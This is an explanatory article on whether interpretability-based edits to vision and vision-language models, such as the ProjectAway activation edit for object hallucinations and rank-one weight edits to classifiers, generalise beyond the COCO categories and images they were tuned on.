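# Do interpretability-based edits to vision models generalise beyond the objects they were tuned on?

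## What is an interpretability-based edit, and what would it mean for one to generalise?

An interpretability-based edit is a change to a neural network based on a finding about how the network works internally. Researchers work out where a model represents something, such as a dog, a snowy road or a painter's style, and then alter that part of the model, hoping to change the matching behaviour and nothing else. In models that handle images, one common aim is to stop the model from describing objects that are not in the picture. Other edits aim to make a classifier ignore a misleading background, or to keep an image generator from drawing a given subject. Researchers can fairly easily check whether an edit works on the kind of image they designed it with. It is harder to know whether the edit works on anything else, and whether the model has lost the concept or still represents it but no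 longer shows it in its output.

### Representations and directions

A neural network processes an image in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, combines them using weights (parameters learned during training), and passes on a new list. The list that a layer computes for an image, a small patch of an image, or a word is called a representation. We can think of a representation with a thousand numbers as a point in a thousand-dimensional space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point.

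Here, a concept is a property that a person can recognise and label. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) gives wearing a hat, being a taxi and being yellow as examples. The paper studies vision-language models (VLMs), which take in an image and text and answer in text. Many edits assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in a layer's space, and that an input's representation extends further in that direction the more strongly the input shows the concept. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the idea with cats. Different cats all score high on furriness, pointy-earedness and many other features, so their representations lie close together and form a cat region.

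Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that a layer had only two numbers and that "dog" ran along the first axis. A patch with the representation (3, 4) would have a dog component of 3, and an edit that took this component away would leave (0, 4). Real directions usually run across many axes at once, but the operation is the same. If *h* is the representation and *d* is an arrow of length one in the dog direction, the dot product *h·d* gives the size of the component, and

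$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

is the representation without it. One complication is that a model may hold more concepts than a layer has dimensions. On the superposition hypothesis, which *Decoder-as-a-Probe* also sets out, it manages this by giving concepts directions that are nearly but not exactly perpendicular, and by having only a few concepts active at a time. Subtracting one direction then disturbs its neighbours a little.

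It is unsettled how far concepts can be treated as directions. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes two claims: that a flat boundary divides the images that have a concept from those that lack it, and that switching the concept on moves every representation in the same direction, whatever else the image contains. Many modern models satisfy the first claim, but this does not guarantee the second, which must hold for an edit that moves every image's representation in one fixed direction. The paper also treats it as an open question whether such structure carries over between settings that look nothing alike.

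Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the claim "this concept is a direction" can be tested only after someone names the model, layer, concept and dataset. Their opening example is GloVe, an early set of word vectors, which scored 75% on one test of analogies like king-and-queen and below 30% on a larger one. Their supporting cases come almost entirely from language models. One of their few entries for a vision model, DINOv2, is a counterexample because its representations of handwritten digits gather around central points instead of lying along directions. So a dog direction found in one layer, on one collection of photographs, is evidence about that layer and those photographs, and any broader claim needs its own test.

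### Finding the place and changing it

Ordinary fine-tuning shows the model more examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights, often millions of them, to reduce those errors. The optimisation determines where in the network the changes occur. An interpretability-based edit starts by finding how the model represents a concept, such as "dog". A researcher might average the model's representations of many photographs with dogs, subtract the average for photographs without dogs, and use the difference as the dog direction. Or the researcher might train a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept from the model's representations without changing the model. A linear probe computes *w·h + b*, where *h* is the representation, and classifies the image as "dog" when the result is positive. Its *w* is another candidate for the dog direction.

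The second step comes in two forms. An activation edit changes the representations while the model runs and leaves the weights alone, so turning it off restores the original model. *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such edit for VLMs, ProjectAway, which subtracts from each image patch's representation some multiple of its component along the vector for an object's name.

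A weight edit permanently changes a model's parameters. Suppose a classifier calls every vehicle on a snowy road a snowplough, and an engineer has found the snow direction *d* at some layer. The next layer multiplies each representation by a weight matrix *W*. If the engineer replaces *W* with *W(I − ddᵀ)*, where *I* is the identity matrix, the same subtraction as before becomes part of the parameters, and the layer computes what it would have computed if the snow component were zero. Many networks have connections that skip layers, so the component can still reach later layers by another route, and the engineer would have to edit every matrix that receives it. Engineers can limit an activation edit to images where they suspect a mistake, but this weight edit affects every image, including those where the snow matters.

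### COCO and CHAIR

An object hallucination is a mention of an object that is not in the image. Counting hallucinations requires labels thorough enough to show which objects are absent as well as which are present. Few datasets have such labels, but COCO does for 80 categories. In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) gathered 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes and chose 91 kinds of object that a four-year-old would recognise. They dropped candidates for which they could not easily find more than 5,000 examples, and they left out background material such as sky and grass. The 2014 release covers 80 of the 91 categories. They did not outline the other 11, which include hat, shoe, mirror, window and door, in some cases because there were too many of these objects or because their boundaries were hard to agree on.

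The 80 categories are thus common objects by design, and they are also familiar to the models. *THRONE* (2024), a later hallucination benchmark, uses COCO partly because many VLMs were trained on COCO data. The other reasons are that COCO's labels cover about 99% of the categories present in an image and that its pictures mostly show complex scenes that suit long descriptions.

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, built the standard score, CHAIR, on these labels. A program picks out the object words in a caption, maps synonyms to COCO categories ("player" counts as "person"), and checks each against the objects that COCO's annotators outlined or mentioned in their own captions. The score has two versions, one per object and one per caption:

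$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Rohrbach and colleagues tested captioning models on a photograph of a woman on the phone. One model described her as talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, though the photograph shows no bench. The caption mentions three COCO objects (person, cell phone, bench), one of them false, so its per-object score is 1/3 and its per-caption score is 1. A second model wrote only that a woman is talking on a cell phone. Together, the two captions contain five object mentions, one of them false, so CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is 1/5, or 20%. One of the two captions contains a hallucination, so CHAIR<sub>s</sub> is 50%. Lower is better for both metrics.

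If a third model writes that the woman is talking on a cell phone in front of a mirror, and there is no mirror either, the caption scores a perfect zero because "mirror" is not on CHAIR's list. *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed list with a language model that extracts the objects a caption names. It correctly identified 13.6% more hallucinated objects than CHAIR on a set of COCO captions, and 30.8% more on nocaps, a dataset whose objects extend beyond COCO's categories.

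Shorter captions also tend to score better on CHAIR, because a caption that names fewer objects has fewer chances to be wrong. Careful users therefore also report recall (how many of the objects that are present the caption names). CHAIR is still in common use. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that an activation edit lowered CHAIR<sub>s</sub> from 51.0 to 30.8 and CHAIR<sub>i</sub> from 15.2 to 11.4. The 2018 captioning models had per-caption scores between 7.4 and 17.7. Current VLMs look worse, probably largely because they write whole paragraphs rather than single sentences as the older models did.

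### Kinds of transfer

An edit generalises if it keeps its intended effect on data that wasn't used to choose it. For example, an edit tuned on COCO photographs to stop a VLM from inventing objects generalises if it also works on other data. This can mean several things, some more demanding than others.

| Kind of transfer | What is new at the test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New images | Only the photographs | Other COCO photographs in which the model tends to invent a bench |
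| Held-out category | An object that played no part in building the edit or choosing its settings | Photographs in which the model invents a violin |
| New dataset | The source and style of the images, and often the list of objects | nocaps, or Objects365, which VLM training rarely includes |
| New model | The network | A VLM with a different image encoder |
| New task | What the model has to do | Answering "Is there a bench in the image?" instead of writing a caption |

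The order is rough, since a new dataset full of dogs and chairs may be easier than a held-out category in a familiar setting. What carries over also matters. ProjectAway computes a new vector from each object's name, so an edit for "violin" would reuse only the settings for which layer to edit and how strongly. Even less carries over to a new model. A direction in one network's space has no meaning in another's, which may not have the same number of dimensions, so at most the method can transfer. Jiang and colleagues tuned their settings separately for the two VLMs they studied and ended up editing layer 1 in one and layer 19 in the other.

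Most published tests belong in the table's first row. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) is typical, though more explicit than many. It selects its settings on COCO training images, then reports CHAIR on 500 other COCO images with the official COCO vocabulary. Using separate images guards against settings that suit only the photographs used for tuning. But the settings were chosen to work best on COCO's 80 object categories, and the test covers only those 80, so the score would not change if the edit did nothing for violins or made the model invent more of them. Other benchmarks do not necessarily fill this gap. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) lists 27 hallucination benchmarks for image-to-text models, and by a count of its table, 14 draw on COCO.

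There is some reason to expect the later rows to be harder, though the older evidence concerns unedited models. Rohrbach and colleagues trained one captioning model on different portions of COCO. It hallucinated in 8.4% of captions on the usual test images, in 11.3% when the test paired objects that had not appeared together in training, and in 12.1% when training had left out some of the objects. Among newer models, some VLMs, including LLaVA, hallucinated more on web images than on COCO images in Chen and colleagues' Hal-Eval benchmark, possibly because they were trained so heavily on COCO. An edit therefore has more hallucination to correct, and perhaps a different kind, on images unlike those it was tuned on.

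Evaluating models outside COCO also requires new labels. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) tested models on COCO as the familiar case and nocaps as the unfamiliar one, and CHAIR works on nocaps only with a predefined list of categories.

### Suppression and removal

Where an edit works (transfer) is a separate question from whether it suppresses a concept or removes it. A concept is suppressed if it no longer appears in the output under test, whether or not it remains inside the model. It is removed if nobody can use any of a stated class of tests to read it from the model or get the model to produce it. "Erasure" can mean either. The "removal rate" that Jiang and colleagues report is the share of objects that drop out of the caption, so it measures suppression.

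Rohrbach and colleagues provide an unusually clear example of an edit that corrects a model's output without removing the cause of the error, though they made it to study other metrics, not to fix the model. For each image, they reduced a captioning model's probability of producing any word for an absent COCO object to almost zero. The unrestricted model had described one picture as a cat lying on the ground with a frisbee, although there was no cat. The restricted model instead described a black and white animal lying on the ground, which CHAIR did not count as an error. The intervention changed only the final choice of words, so whatever had made the model identify a cat was still in place.

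An edit can suppress a concept across datasets without removing it from the model. A ban on the word "dog" and all its synonyms would work equally well on COCO photographs, cartoons and X-rays, but a probe could still detect "dog" in the layers below, and the model might still answer correctly when asked whether the animal barks. An edit can also remove a concept, as far as linear probes can detect, on one dataset only. For example, an edit might fit COCO photographs so well that no linear probe could predict "dog" on them better than a constant guess, a property called linear guardedness. In pencil sketches, the concept might lie along a somewhat different direction, which the edit would leave in place.

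Either of these edits could produce a good CHAIR score on fresh COCO photographs. To tell them apart, researchers need to test for transfer on different datasets and check for removal with probes and recovery tests, in which they try to bring the concept back by changing the model's input, activations or weights.

Lee and colleagues distinguish between reading a concept from a model's representation and showing that the model uses it. If a probe still finds "dog" after an edit, the information is there, but the model may not act on it. A probe can also miss information because it tests for the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues' survey describes a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces were only 62 to 75% accurate, so an investigator who stopped there would have concluded that the network hardly represented the board. When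 the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%.

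## How does erasing an object from a vision-language model work, and what was it tuned on?

ProjectAway edits a vision-language model's activations to remove invented objects from its captions. Jiang and colleagues released it in October 2024 and published it at ICLR 2025. The method first scores how strongly the model represents each object a caption mentions. It then subtracts the vectors of the low-scoring objects from the model's representation of the picture, and the model writes a new caption.

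Jiang and colleagues built ProjectAway for the seven-billion-parameter versions of two 2023 VLMs, LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP. In both, a vision encoder turns the picture into representations, and a mapping network converts these into image tokens, which are vectors of the kind the language model uses for words. The language model processes the image tokens together with the prompt and writes the answer. LLaVA uses 576 image tokens, one for each patch in a 24-by-24 grid. InstructBLIP uses 32 for the whole picture, according to *OPERA* (2023), which introduced a rival method for reducing hallucinations. ProjectAway edits the image tokens inside the language model and does not change the vision encoder.

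### Reading objects from image tokens

At its last layer, a language model multiplies a representation by an unembedding matrix, *W<sub>U</sub>*, which has one row for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. This gives each word or fragment a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist suggested the logit lens, which applies the same matrix at earlier layers to see which words score highest before processing is complete. Jiang and colleagues applied it to image tokens, although the model never has to predict a word at those positions.

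*Encoded but Unused* (2026) gives the example of a photograph of a plate. For the tokens that cover the plate, the lens returns nothing useful in the early layers, but from the middle layers onward it returns "plate", "white" and "round". When the image comes before the question, these readings depend only on the image, because a token can use information only from the tokens before it.

Jiang and colleagues condense the readings into one number per object, which they call internal confidence. If *h<sub>l</sub>(k<sub>i</sub>)* is the representation of image token *i* at layer *l*, the internal confidence in object *o* is

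$$c_o = \max_{l,\,i}\ \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, h_l(k_i)\big)_o$$

This is the highest probability that the lens assigns to the object's name at any patch and layer. If the name consists of several fragments, only the most probable one counts. Taking the maximum suits small objects, which may fill only one patch, but a single spuriously high probability can make an absent object look present.

LLaVA described one photograph as a man and a young girl on a horse, with a bench and a dining table in the background. Its internal confidence was 96.3% for the horse, 29.7% for the girl and 2.4% for the dining table. To test whether internal confidence separates real objects from hallucinated ones more generally, Jiang and colleagues collected the objects that LLaVA and InstructBLIP mentioned in captions for 5,000 COCO training images, and ranked them by internal confidence. They report the area under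 the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen real object scores higher than a randomly chosen hallucinated one. The probability that the model assigned to the word as it wrote the caption had an AUC of 0.55 for InstructBLIP and 0.47 for LLaVA, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Internal confidence was clearly better, at 0.83 and 0.68, but for LLaVA it still ranked nearly a third of such pairs in the wrong order.

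Some of the errors come from vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the lens could name the COCO category in each patch. The right category was among the top three predictions for 92.0% of toilet patches but only 0.5% of person patches, and people accounted for about a fifth of all patches. They guess that the model represents a person with a more specific word, such as "skier" or "doctor". Internal confidence therefore partly measures whether a dataset's label matches the word the model uses. For a category outside COCO, nobody can tell in advance whether the lens will usually find its name, as with "toilet", or rarely find it, as with "person".

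Later work found further weaknesses in the logit lens. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a method that matches image tokens to words as they appear in full sentences. Across 15 VLMs and all the layers examined, a GPT-5 judge rated 24% of image tokens interpretable with the logit lens and 68% with the new method. The logit lens did worst in early layers, but it can also fail in late ones. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found late-layer image patches that the lens decoded as commas and articles. After the researchers subtracted a component common to text, the lens decoded them as "bench" or "refrigerator". Internal confidence avoids some of these failures because it takes the maximum across all layers, but a low score can still mean that the lens missed an object the model represents.

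### Subtracting an object

To erase an object, ProjectAway needs a vector for it. Jiang and colleagues feed the object's name, say "hot dog", to the language model and take the representation of the last fragment at a chosen layer. By that point the fragment "dog" has absorbed some information from "hot". Call this vector *t*. At another chosen layer, the method changes every image token *k* whose dot product with *t* is positive:

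$$k' = k - \alpha\,\frac{k\cdot t}{\lVert t\rVert^2}\,t$$

It leaves the other tokens as they are. The number *α* sets the strength.

Suppose *k* = (4, 2) and *t* = (1, 1). The dot product is 4 + 2 = 6 and the squared length of *t* is 2, so the fraction equals 3. With *α* = 1, the edit subtracts (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1). The dot product of (1, −1) with *t* is zero, so no component along the object's vector remains. This is the projection described in the previous section.

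For LLaVA, however, Jiang and colleagues set *α* to 3.5. The edit then subtracts (10.5, 10.5) and leaves (−6.5, −8.5), whose dot product with *t* is −15. The component has changed sign and grown to two and a half times its original size. InstructBLIP's setting of 1.5 gives (−0.5, −2.5), with a dot product of −3, so the component is reversed at half its size. In general,

$$k'\cdot t = (1-\alpha)\,(k\cdot t)$$

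and only *α* = 1 makes this zero.

The method skips tokens with a negative dot product because, with *α* above 1, the formula would turn their negative component into a positive one and add the object to patches that had no sign of it.

The name ProjectAway, and the paper's description of the method as orthogonalisation, therefore fit neither of the settings that Jiang and colleagues used. Both settings push the image tokens' "dog" component past zero, making it negative. A token with a strongly negative "dog" component may not resemble one the model would compute for a patch without a dog. The information also remains, since anyone who knew *α* could largely work out the old component from the new one. In a real layer with thousands of dimensions, the component along *t* may be a small part of the token, so the overall change may be much milder than in the two-dimensional example.

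The edit and the lens also use different vectors. The edit subtracts a representation taken from the middle of the network, while the lens compares an image token with the object's row in *W<sub>U</sub>*. Pushing the component along *t* below zero therefore may not lower the lens's reading by the same amount, or at all.

### Where the settings came from

For each model, ProjectAway has four settings that someone has to choose. None is specific to an object.

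| Setting | InstructBLIP | LLaVA 1.5 | Images used to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer at which to edit the image tokens | 1 | 19 | 500 COCO training images with at least one hallucination |
| Layer that supplies the object's vector | 2 | 21 | The same 500 |
| Strength, *α* | 1.5 | 3.5 | The same 500 |
| Internal confidence below which an object counts as hallucinated | 0.2 | 0.1 | Not stated |

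Jiang and colleagues tried every pairing of the two layers, including the input to the first layer, and measured how much each pairing reduced the number of hallucinated objects. They rejected any pairing that also reduced the number of real objects in the captions. Using the best pair, they then raised *α* until it removed as many hallucinations as possible without losing real objects. At higher values the captions became nonsense and named no objects.

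In LLaVA, many pairings in the middle layers worked. In InstructBLIP, most pairings removed real objects, and only edits in the first few layers were very useful. Jiang and colleagues say they do not fully understand why, but suggest that the difference comes from training. LLaVA's developers trained its language model further on images and text together, which may have aligned its representations of images and words. InstructBLIP's developers froze the language model and trained only the mapping network, so a word's vector may correspond less exactly to the same object in an image.

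Results from Krojer and colleagues complicate this explanation. They built nine VLMs with frozen language models, and in all of them most image tokens matched sensible words at every layer, so freezing the language model doesn't generally prevent alignment. But those models used a simple mapping network that keeps one token per patch, whereas InstructBLIP has only 32 tokens for a whole picture. Each of its tokens probably mixes several objects, which would make subtracting one object's vector more likely to damage the others. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

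Jiang and colleagues tested the finished method on 500 other COCO images from a standard validation set. They had not used these images to choose the layers or the strength, but they counted objects with CHAIR in both tuning and testing, so both stages covered only COCO's 80 categories.

How much this matters depends on how closely a few settings can be fitted to 80 categories. Choosing a layer and a strength leaves little room to overfit to particular objects, and each new object gets its own vector. But Jiang and colleagues chose the settings by the total number of hallucinations, which a few frequent categories can dominate. A setting that worked well for chairs but did nothing for rarer objects could still have scored best. They note that their search offers a range of reasonable alternatives if the reduction in hallucinations does not generalise beyond their samples.

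### What happened to the captions

In the final test, ProjectAway reduced the number of hallucinated objects in 500 captions from 564 to 419 for InstructBLIP (25.7%) and from 583 to 444 for LLaVA (23.8%). The starting figures come from beam search, which keeps several candidate captions in play and picks the best at the end. ProjectAway also used beam search, so this comparison isolates the edit's effect. Other comparisons also matter to someone choosing a method for practical use. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at each step, produced 512 hallucinated objects for InstructBLIP and 532 for LLaVA without any edit. OPERA produced 472 and 462, which is 53 and 18 more than ProjectAway.

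The column labels for the CHAIR scores appear to be swapped in the paper's table for this test. The table gives unedited InstructBLIP a per-object score of 53.4 and a per-caption score of 14.6, but elsewhere in the paper the same model scores 15.0 per object and 54.1 per caption. The raw counts also suggest a swap, because if only 14.6% of the 500 captions contained a hallucination, the 564 hallucinated objects would all be in 73 captions, almost eight in each. *OPERA* reports similar scores for InstructBLIP with beam search, 15.8 per object and 55.6 per caption, although its printed formulas for the two scores are also swapped. With the labels exchanged, ProjectAway cut the share of captions with a hallucination from 53.4% to 43.8% for InstructBLIP and from 52.4% to 42.0% for LLaVA. The share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell from 14.6% to 12.5% for InstructBLIP and from 15.0%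 to 12.2% for LLaVA.

The table has no column for real objects, so it cannot show whether the edited captions left more of them out. Some loss is possible, because the detector flags some real objects as hallucinations. Jiang and colleagues accepted this when choosing the cutoffs, reasoning that real objects are hard to erase anyway.

An earlier, separate experiment on 5,000 COCO training images used COCO's labels instead of internal confidence to tell real objects from hallucinated ones. Erasing one hallucinated object at a time removed it from the caption in 83.3% of cases for InstructBLIP and 86.0% for LLaVA. When all of an image's hallucinated objects were erased together, the rates were 74.3% and 72.8%.

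Hallucinations fell by less overall than these removal rates suggest. InstructBLIP's original captions contained 4,545 hallucinated objects. If the edit removed 74.3% of them, about 1,170 should have remained, but the edited captions contained 2,672, so roughly 1,500 were presumably new. The same arithmetic for LLaVA gives about 2,160 new hallucinations among the 3,348 in its edited captions. These estimates are rough because they assume that the removal rate is a simple share of all hallucinated objects, but the gap is too wide to come from rounding. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model may replace a deleted hallucination with an object it is more confident in. Most of the replacements seem to have been other hallucinations, since the number of real objects rose by only 11 for InstructBLIP and 8 for LLaVA.

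### Why real objects resist the edit

Jiang and colleagues also tried to erase objects that were really in the picture. These disappeared from the caption in only 16.2% of cases for InstructBLIP and 6.9% for LLaVA. This is convenient for repairing captions, because a mistaken edit does little harm, but it is much less encouraging as evidence that the edit erases concepts. The model usually still mentions a dog in plain view after the edit has reversed the "dog" component in every patch that had one, so the edit has not even suppressed the concept.

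According to Jiang and colleagues, hallucinated objects are easier to remove because they leave weaker traces in the image tokens. The model's lower internal confidence in hallucinated objects fits this account. But the strength of the trace along *t* cannot be the whole explanation, because the edit subtracts in proportion to it. With LLaVA's setting, a component of 2 becomes −5 and a component of 20 becomes −50. A stronger trace ends up further below zero, so if the model relied on that component alone, a real dog should be at least as easy to erase as a hallucinated one.

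A likelier reason is that the model represents a real object in many ways that the vector for its name does not capture. The tokens on the plate also read as "white" and "round", and a dog's patches presumably encode fur, ears and legs. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) replaced all the tokens at an object's location with an average token in LLaVA 1.5 and a related model. This damaged the models' ability to identify the object more than replacing a similar number of random tokens did. Replacing the tokens removes information about the fur and ears along with the name, whereas ProjectAway subtracts only the name's direction. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that LLaVA models also use some background tokens to identify an object. ProjectAway edits background tokens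 too, but only those with a positive component along the object's vector.

Timing may partly explain why real objects survive the edit in LLaVA. A probe in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) detected whether an object was present from LLaVA's representations at layer 8, with an AUC of 0.958, but ProjectAway edits layer 19. By then, information about the object may already have passed from the image tokens to the prompt and caption tokens. *What's in the Image?* (2024) shows that information does flow this way, but it places the attention that best picks out image details in layers 16 to 24 of LLaVA, so an edit at layer 19 would be only partly late. Timing is a harder explanation to support in InstructBLIP, where real objects survived in more than 80% of cases even though the edit comes at layer 1, before much information can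 have passed between tokens.

Hallucinated objects may also simply be easy to disrupt. Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) traced many hallucinations in captioning models to learned patterns of language. One model added a fork to its caption for a plate of broccoli, and "fork" was also the top prediction of a language model given only the preceding words. If hallucinations came from such patterns alone, editing the image tokens should hardly affect them, yet ProjectAway removed more than four in five hallucinated objects. The edit may have removed faint evidence for these objects from the image tokens. Or each object may have been one of several about equally likely continuations, so that almost any disturbance would have changed the model's output. The large number of new hallucinations in the edited captions favours the second explanation. Subtracting the vector of an unrelated object, or a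 random vector of the same size, would help to decide between them, but the ProjectAway paper has no such control.

An informal 2026 blog post, *reading into vlm hallucinations using the jacobian lens*, tests a different edit to LLaVA 1.5, which swaps the components for two concepts at the prompt and image positions. Swapping "dog" for "cat" led the model to describe a Dalmatian as a cat with black and white spots, while swapping two unrelated words at the same strength changed nothing. This is slight evidence, from only 39 images and 13 categories, but it suggests that the direction of an edit matters and that edits can change how the model identifies objects that are really in the image. Changing the dog to a cat required a strength above 1, as in ProjectAway. The description kept the Dalmatian's spots, which fits the idea that the model represents a real object in many directions at once.

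Jiang and colleagues' choice of settings probably also widened the gap. They discarded every setting that removed real objects while erasing hallucinated ones, which favoured settings with little effect on real objects. If they had searched for the setting that best erased real dogs, the figure for LLaVA might have been well above 6.9%, perhaps with worse captions. Similar selection may explain a result in *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement* (2025), a study of VLMs that report brand names in logos containing no text. The researchers switched off the 32 coordinates of the mapping network's output that best predicted this error. The error rate on purely symbolic logos fell by 29.6 percentage points, while accuracy on logos with real text fell by only 3.2.

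Two of these explanations, the many directions of a real object and the choice of settings, have the most support and apply to both of Jiang and colleagues' models. Fragility could explain much of the high removal rate for hallucinated objects, but the control needed to measure its share is missing.

### Other models, attributes and images

In a February 2025 revision, Jiang and colleagues added two newer models, LLaVA-NeXT 7B and Cambrian-1 8B. The method carried over to both, but with different settings. They edited layer 24 of each model with a vector from layer 22 and a strength of 2, choosing these values by looking at example captions and at the settings that had worked before. They also raised the confidence cutoff to 0.4 for LLaVA-NeXT and 0.3 for Cambrian-1, so each of the four models had a different cutoff.

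On the same 500 COCO images as in the original test, the share of captions with a hallucination fell from 23.8% to 17.2% for LLaVA-NeXT and from 9.2% to 6.6% for Cambrian-1. Both are reductions of about 28%, close to the earlier results, and this time the paper reports recall, which did not change. For Cambrian-1, however, the drop was only 13 captions, from 46 to 33. A more accurate model makes fewer errors to correct, so a test of this size gives weaker evidence about how well the edit works.

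The revision also applies the edit to attributes, such as an object's colour or the number of objects, in a question-answering dataset called VQA 2.0. For InstructBLIP, Jiang and colleagues kept the same layers and strength but lowered the cutoff to 0.05. They looked for questions about colour and number that the model had answered wrongly, used ProjectAway to correct the answers that had low internal confidence, and gave a few examples of the results. These show that the edit can change an answer about colour, but not how often it succeeds or how often it would spoil a correct answer.

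Outside COCO, only the lens has been measured, not the edit. Jiang and colleagues had LLaVA name the main object in images from ImageNet, a dataset with many more categories, and marked the patches where internal confidence in that name was high. This assigned 76.2% of pixels correctly to object or background, compared with 67.3% using the model's attention. The lens can therefore locate real objects beyond COCO's categories, but the test does not show that internal confidence picks out hallucinated ones there. In the small blog test, the plain logit lens did separate objects in the picture from an absent lamp, which is not a COCO category.

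The only evidence for the edit itself on images outside COCO is three captions. Jiang and colleagues picked the images at random from LLaVA-Bench, a collection of 24 varied pictures, and ran InstructBLIP with its COCO settings. They say they focused on COCO because CHAIR is tied to it and can automatically identify the relevant objects in a caption. For an aerial view of a mountainous coast, the original caption mentions several boats on the water and four people near the shore. The edited caption leaves out the boats and people but mentions several cars parked or driving along a coastal road. Jiang and colleagues present the three examples as consistent with the strong reduction on COCO, but they report no score for these captions that would count the cars.

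## Does an edit made with one object category change others?

ProjectAway computes a new vector for each object it erases, so its results cannot show whether an edit built for one object carries over to another. Weight edits allow a more direct test, because a changed parameter affects every image the model processes. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) edited an image classifier using a single doctored picture of a police van on snow. The edited classifier also made fewer mistakes on other kinds of vehicle photographed in snow. The study used convolutional networks from before vision transformers became widespread, but later studies of classifier editing mostly haven't measured whether edits carry over between objects.

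### Rewriting an association

*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method and used it to change what an image generator draws. The method treats one layer of the network as a memory. At each position in the image, the layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers called the key, by a weight matrix *W* to produce another list, the value. In a generator trained on photographs of churches, the key for the top of a tower may lead to a value that later layers turn into a dome. If an edit makes the layer map that key to the value for a tree, the generator draws trees growing out of towers.

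Changing *W* for one key can also change the output for other keys. Bau and colleagues therefore look for the matrix *W′* that gives the chosen key *k\** its new value *v\** and otherwise disturbs the layer's outputs as little as possible. If the columns of *K* are the existing keys and the columns of *V* are their values, the problem is

$$\min_{W'} \lVert V - W'K \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k^* = v^*$$

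The solution satisfies *W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ* for some vector *Λ*, and the original weights satisfy the same equation without the last term. Subtracting the second equation from the first and writing *C* for *KKᵀ* gives *W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ*. This is a rank-one update, so every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same vector.

In a photograph, a concept such as a snowy road covers many positions, each with its own key. Santurkar and colleagues therefore solve

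$$\min_{\Lambda} \sum_{(i,j)\in S} \big\lVert v^*_{ij} - f(k^*_{ij}; W') \big\rVert \quad \text{with} \quad W' = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}d)^\top$$

Here *S* is the set of positions that the concept covers. The key *k\*<sub>ij</sub>* comes from a picture with a snowy road, and the value *v\*<sub>ij</sub>* comes from the same position in a picture where the road is clear. The function *f* is the layer, including any nonlinear steps after the multiplication. The vector *d* is the main direction that the snowy-road keys share (their top eigenvector), and *C* records which directions the layer's keys usually take. The optimiser adjusts only *Λ*, which determines what the edit adds to the layer's output. In a purely linear layer with a single key, a formula gives *Λ* directly. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which applied the same update to language models, states it as

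$$\Lambda = \frac{v^* - Wk^*}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}$$

The numerator is the gap between the wanted output and the current one.

For any key *k*, whatever image it comes from, the edited layer computes

$$W'k = Wk + \Lambda\,(d^\top C^{-1}k)$$

so every key receives the same addition *Λ*, scaled by one number. Suppose that keys had only two components, one for road and one for snow, and that the layer sees far more road than snow, so that *C* has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A snowy road is (1, 1), and we take this as *d*. Then *C⁻¹d* is (0.01, 1). The scaling number is 1.01 for the snowy road, 0.01 for a clear road (1, 0) and 1 for a ski slope (0, 1). The factor *C⁻¹* has protected clear roads, because the layer uses that direction often, but the ski slope changes almost as much as the snowy road does.

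The formula has no term for the class of the image, so the edit also affects a fire engine on snow if the snow under it produces a key like the one under the police van. It can affect a ski slope for the same reason. Whether that helps or harms depends on what the later layers do with the altered output. The weight edit for snow in the first section, *W(I − ddᵀ)*, is the special case in which *C* is the identity matrix and *Λ* is −*Wd*. That edit deletes the snow component, whereas Santurkar and colleagues redirect "snowy road" to "road".

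Bau and colleagues' edits generalised to new churches, but their experiments could not test transfer between categories because each generator drew only one kind of subject. They edited the church generator to replace domes with spires and checked 10,000 generated images. The edit changed 92% of dome pixels as intended, compared with 41% when they fine-tuned all the weights on the same request. It also disturbed the rest of the picture much less, with a perceptual distance from the original of 0.02, against 0.36 for fine-tuning. The spire edit had rank ten, but a rank-one edit was enough to remove stock-photo watermarks. In 1,000 images, the unedited generator produced 64 visible watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom, and the edited one produced none.

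### From a police van to other vehicles

Santurkar and colleagues took an ImageNet photograph of a police van and made a copy with a snow texture in place of the road. They then edited the last convolutional layer of VGG16, a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so that it would process the snowy copy like the original. They tested the edit on real Flickr photographs of other objects on snowy roads, with about 20 each of racing cars, army tanks, fire trucks, car wheels, school buses and motor scooters, and nine of traffic lights. The edit lowered the error rate across several of these classes, although it was made using only the police van. Fine-tuning on the same picture did not lower error across these classes, whether it changed one layer or all the layers from that one on.

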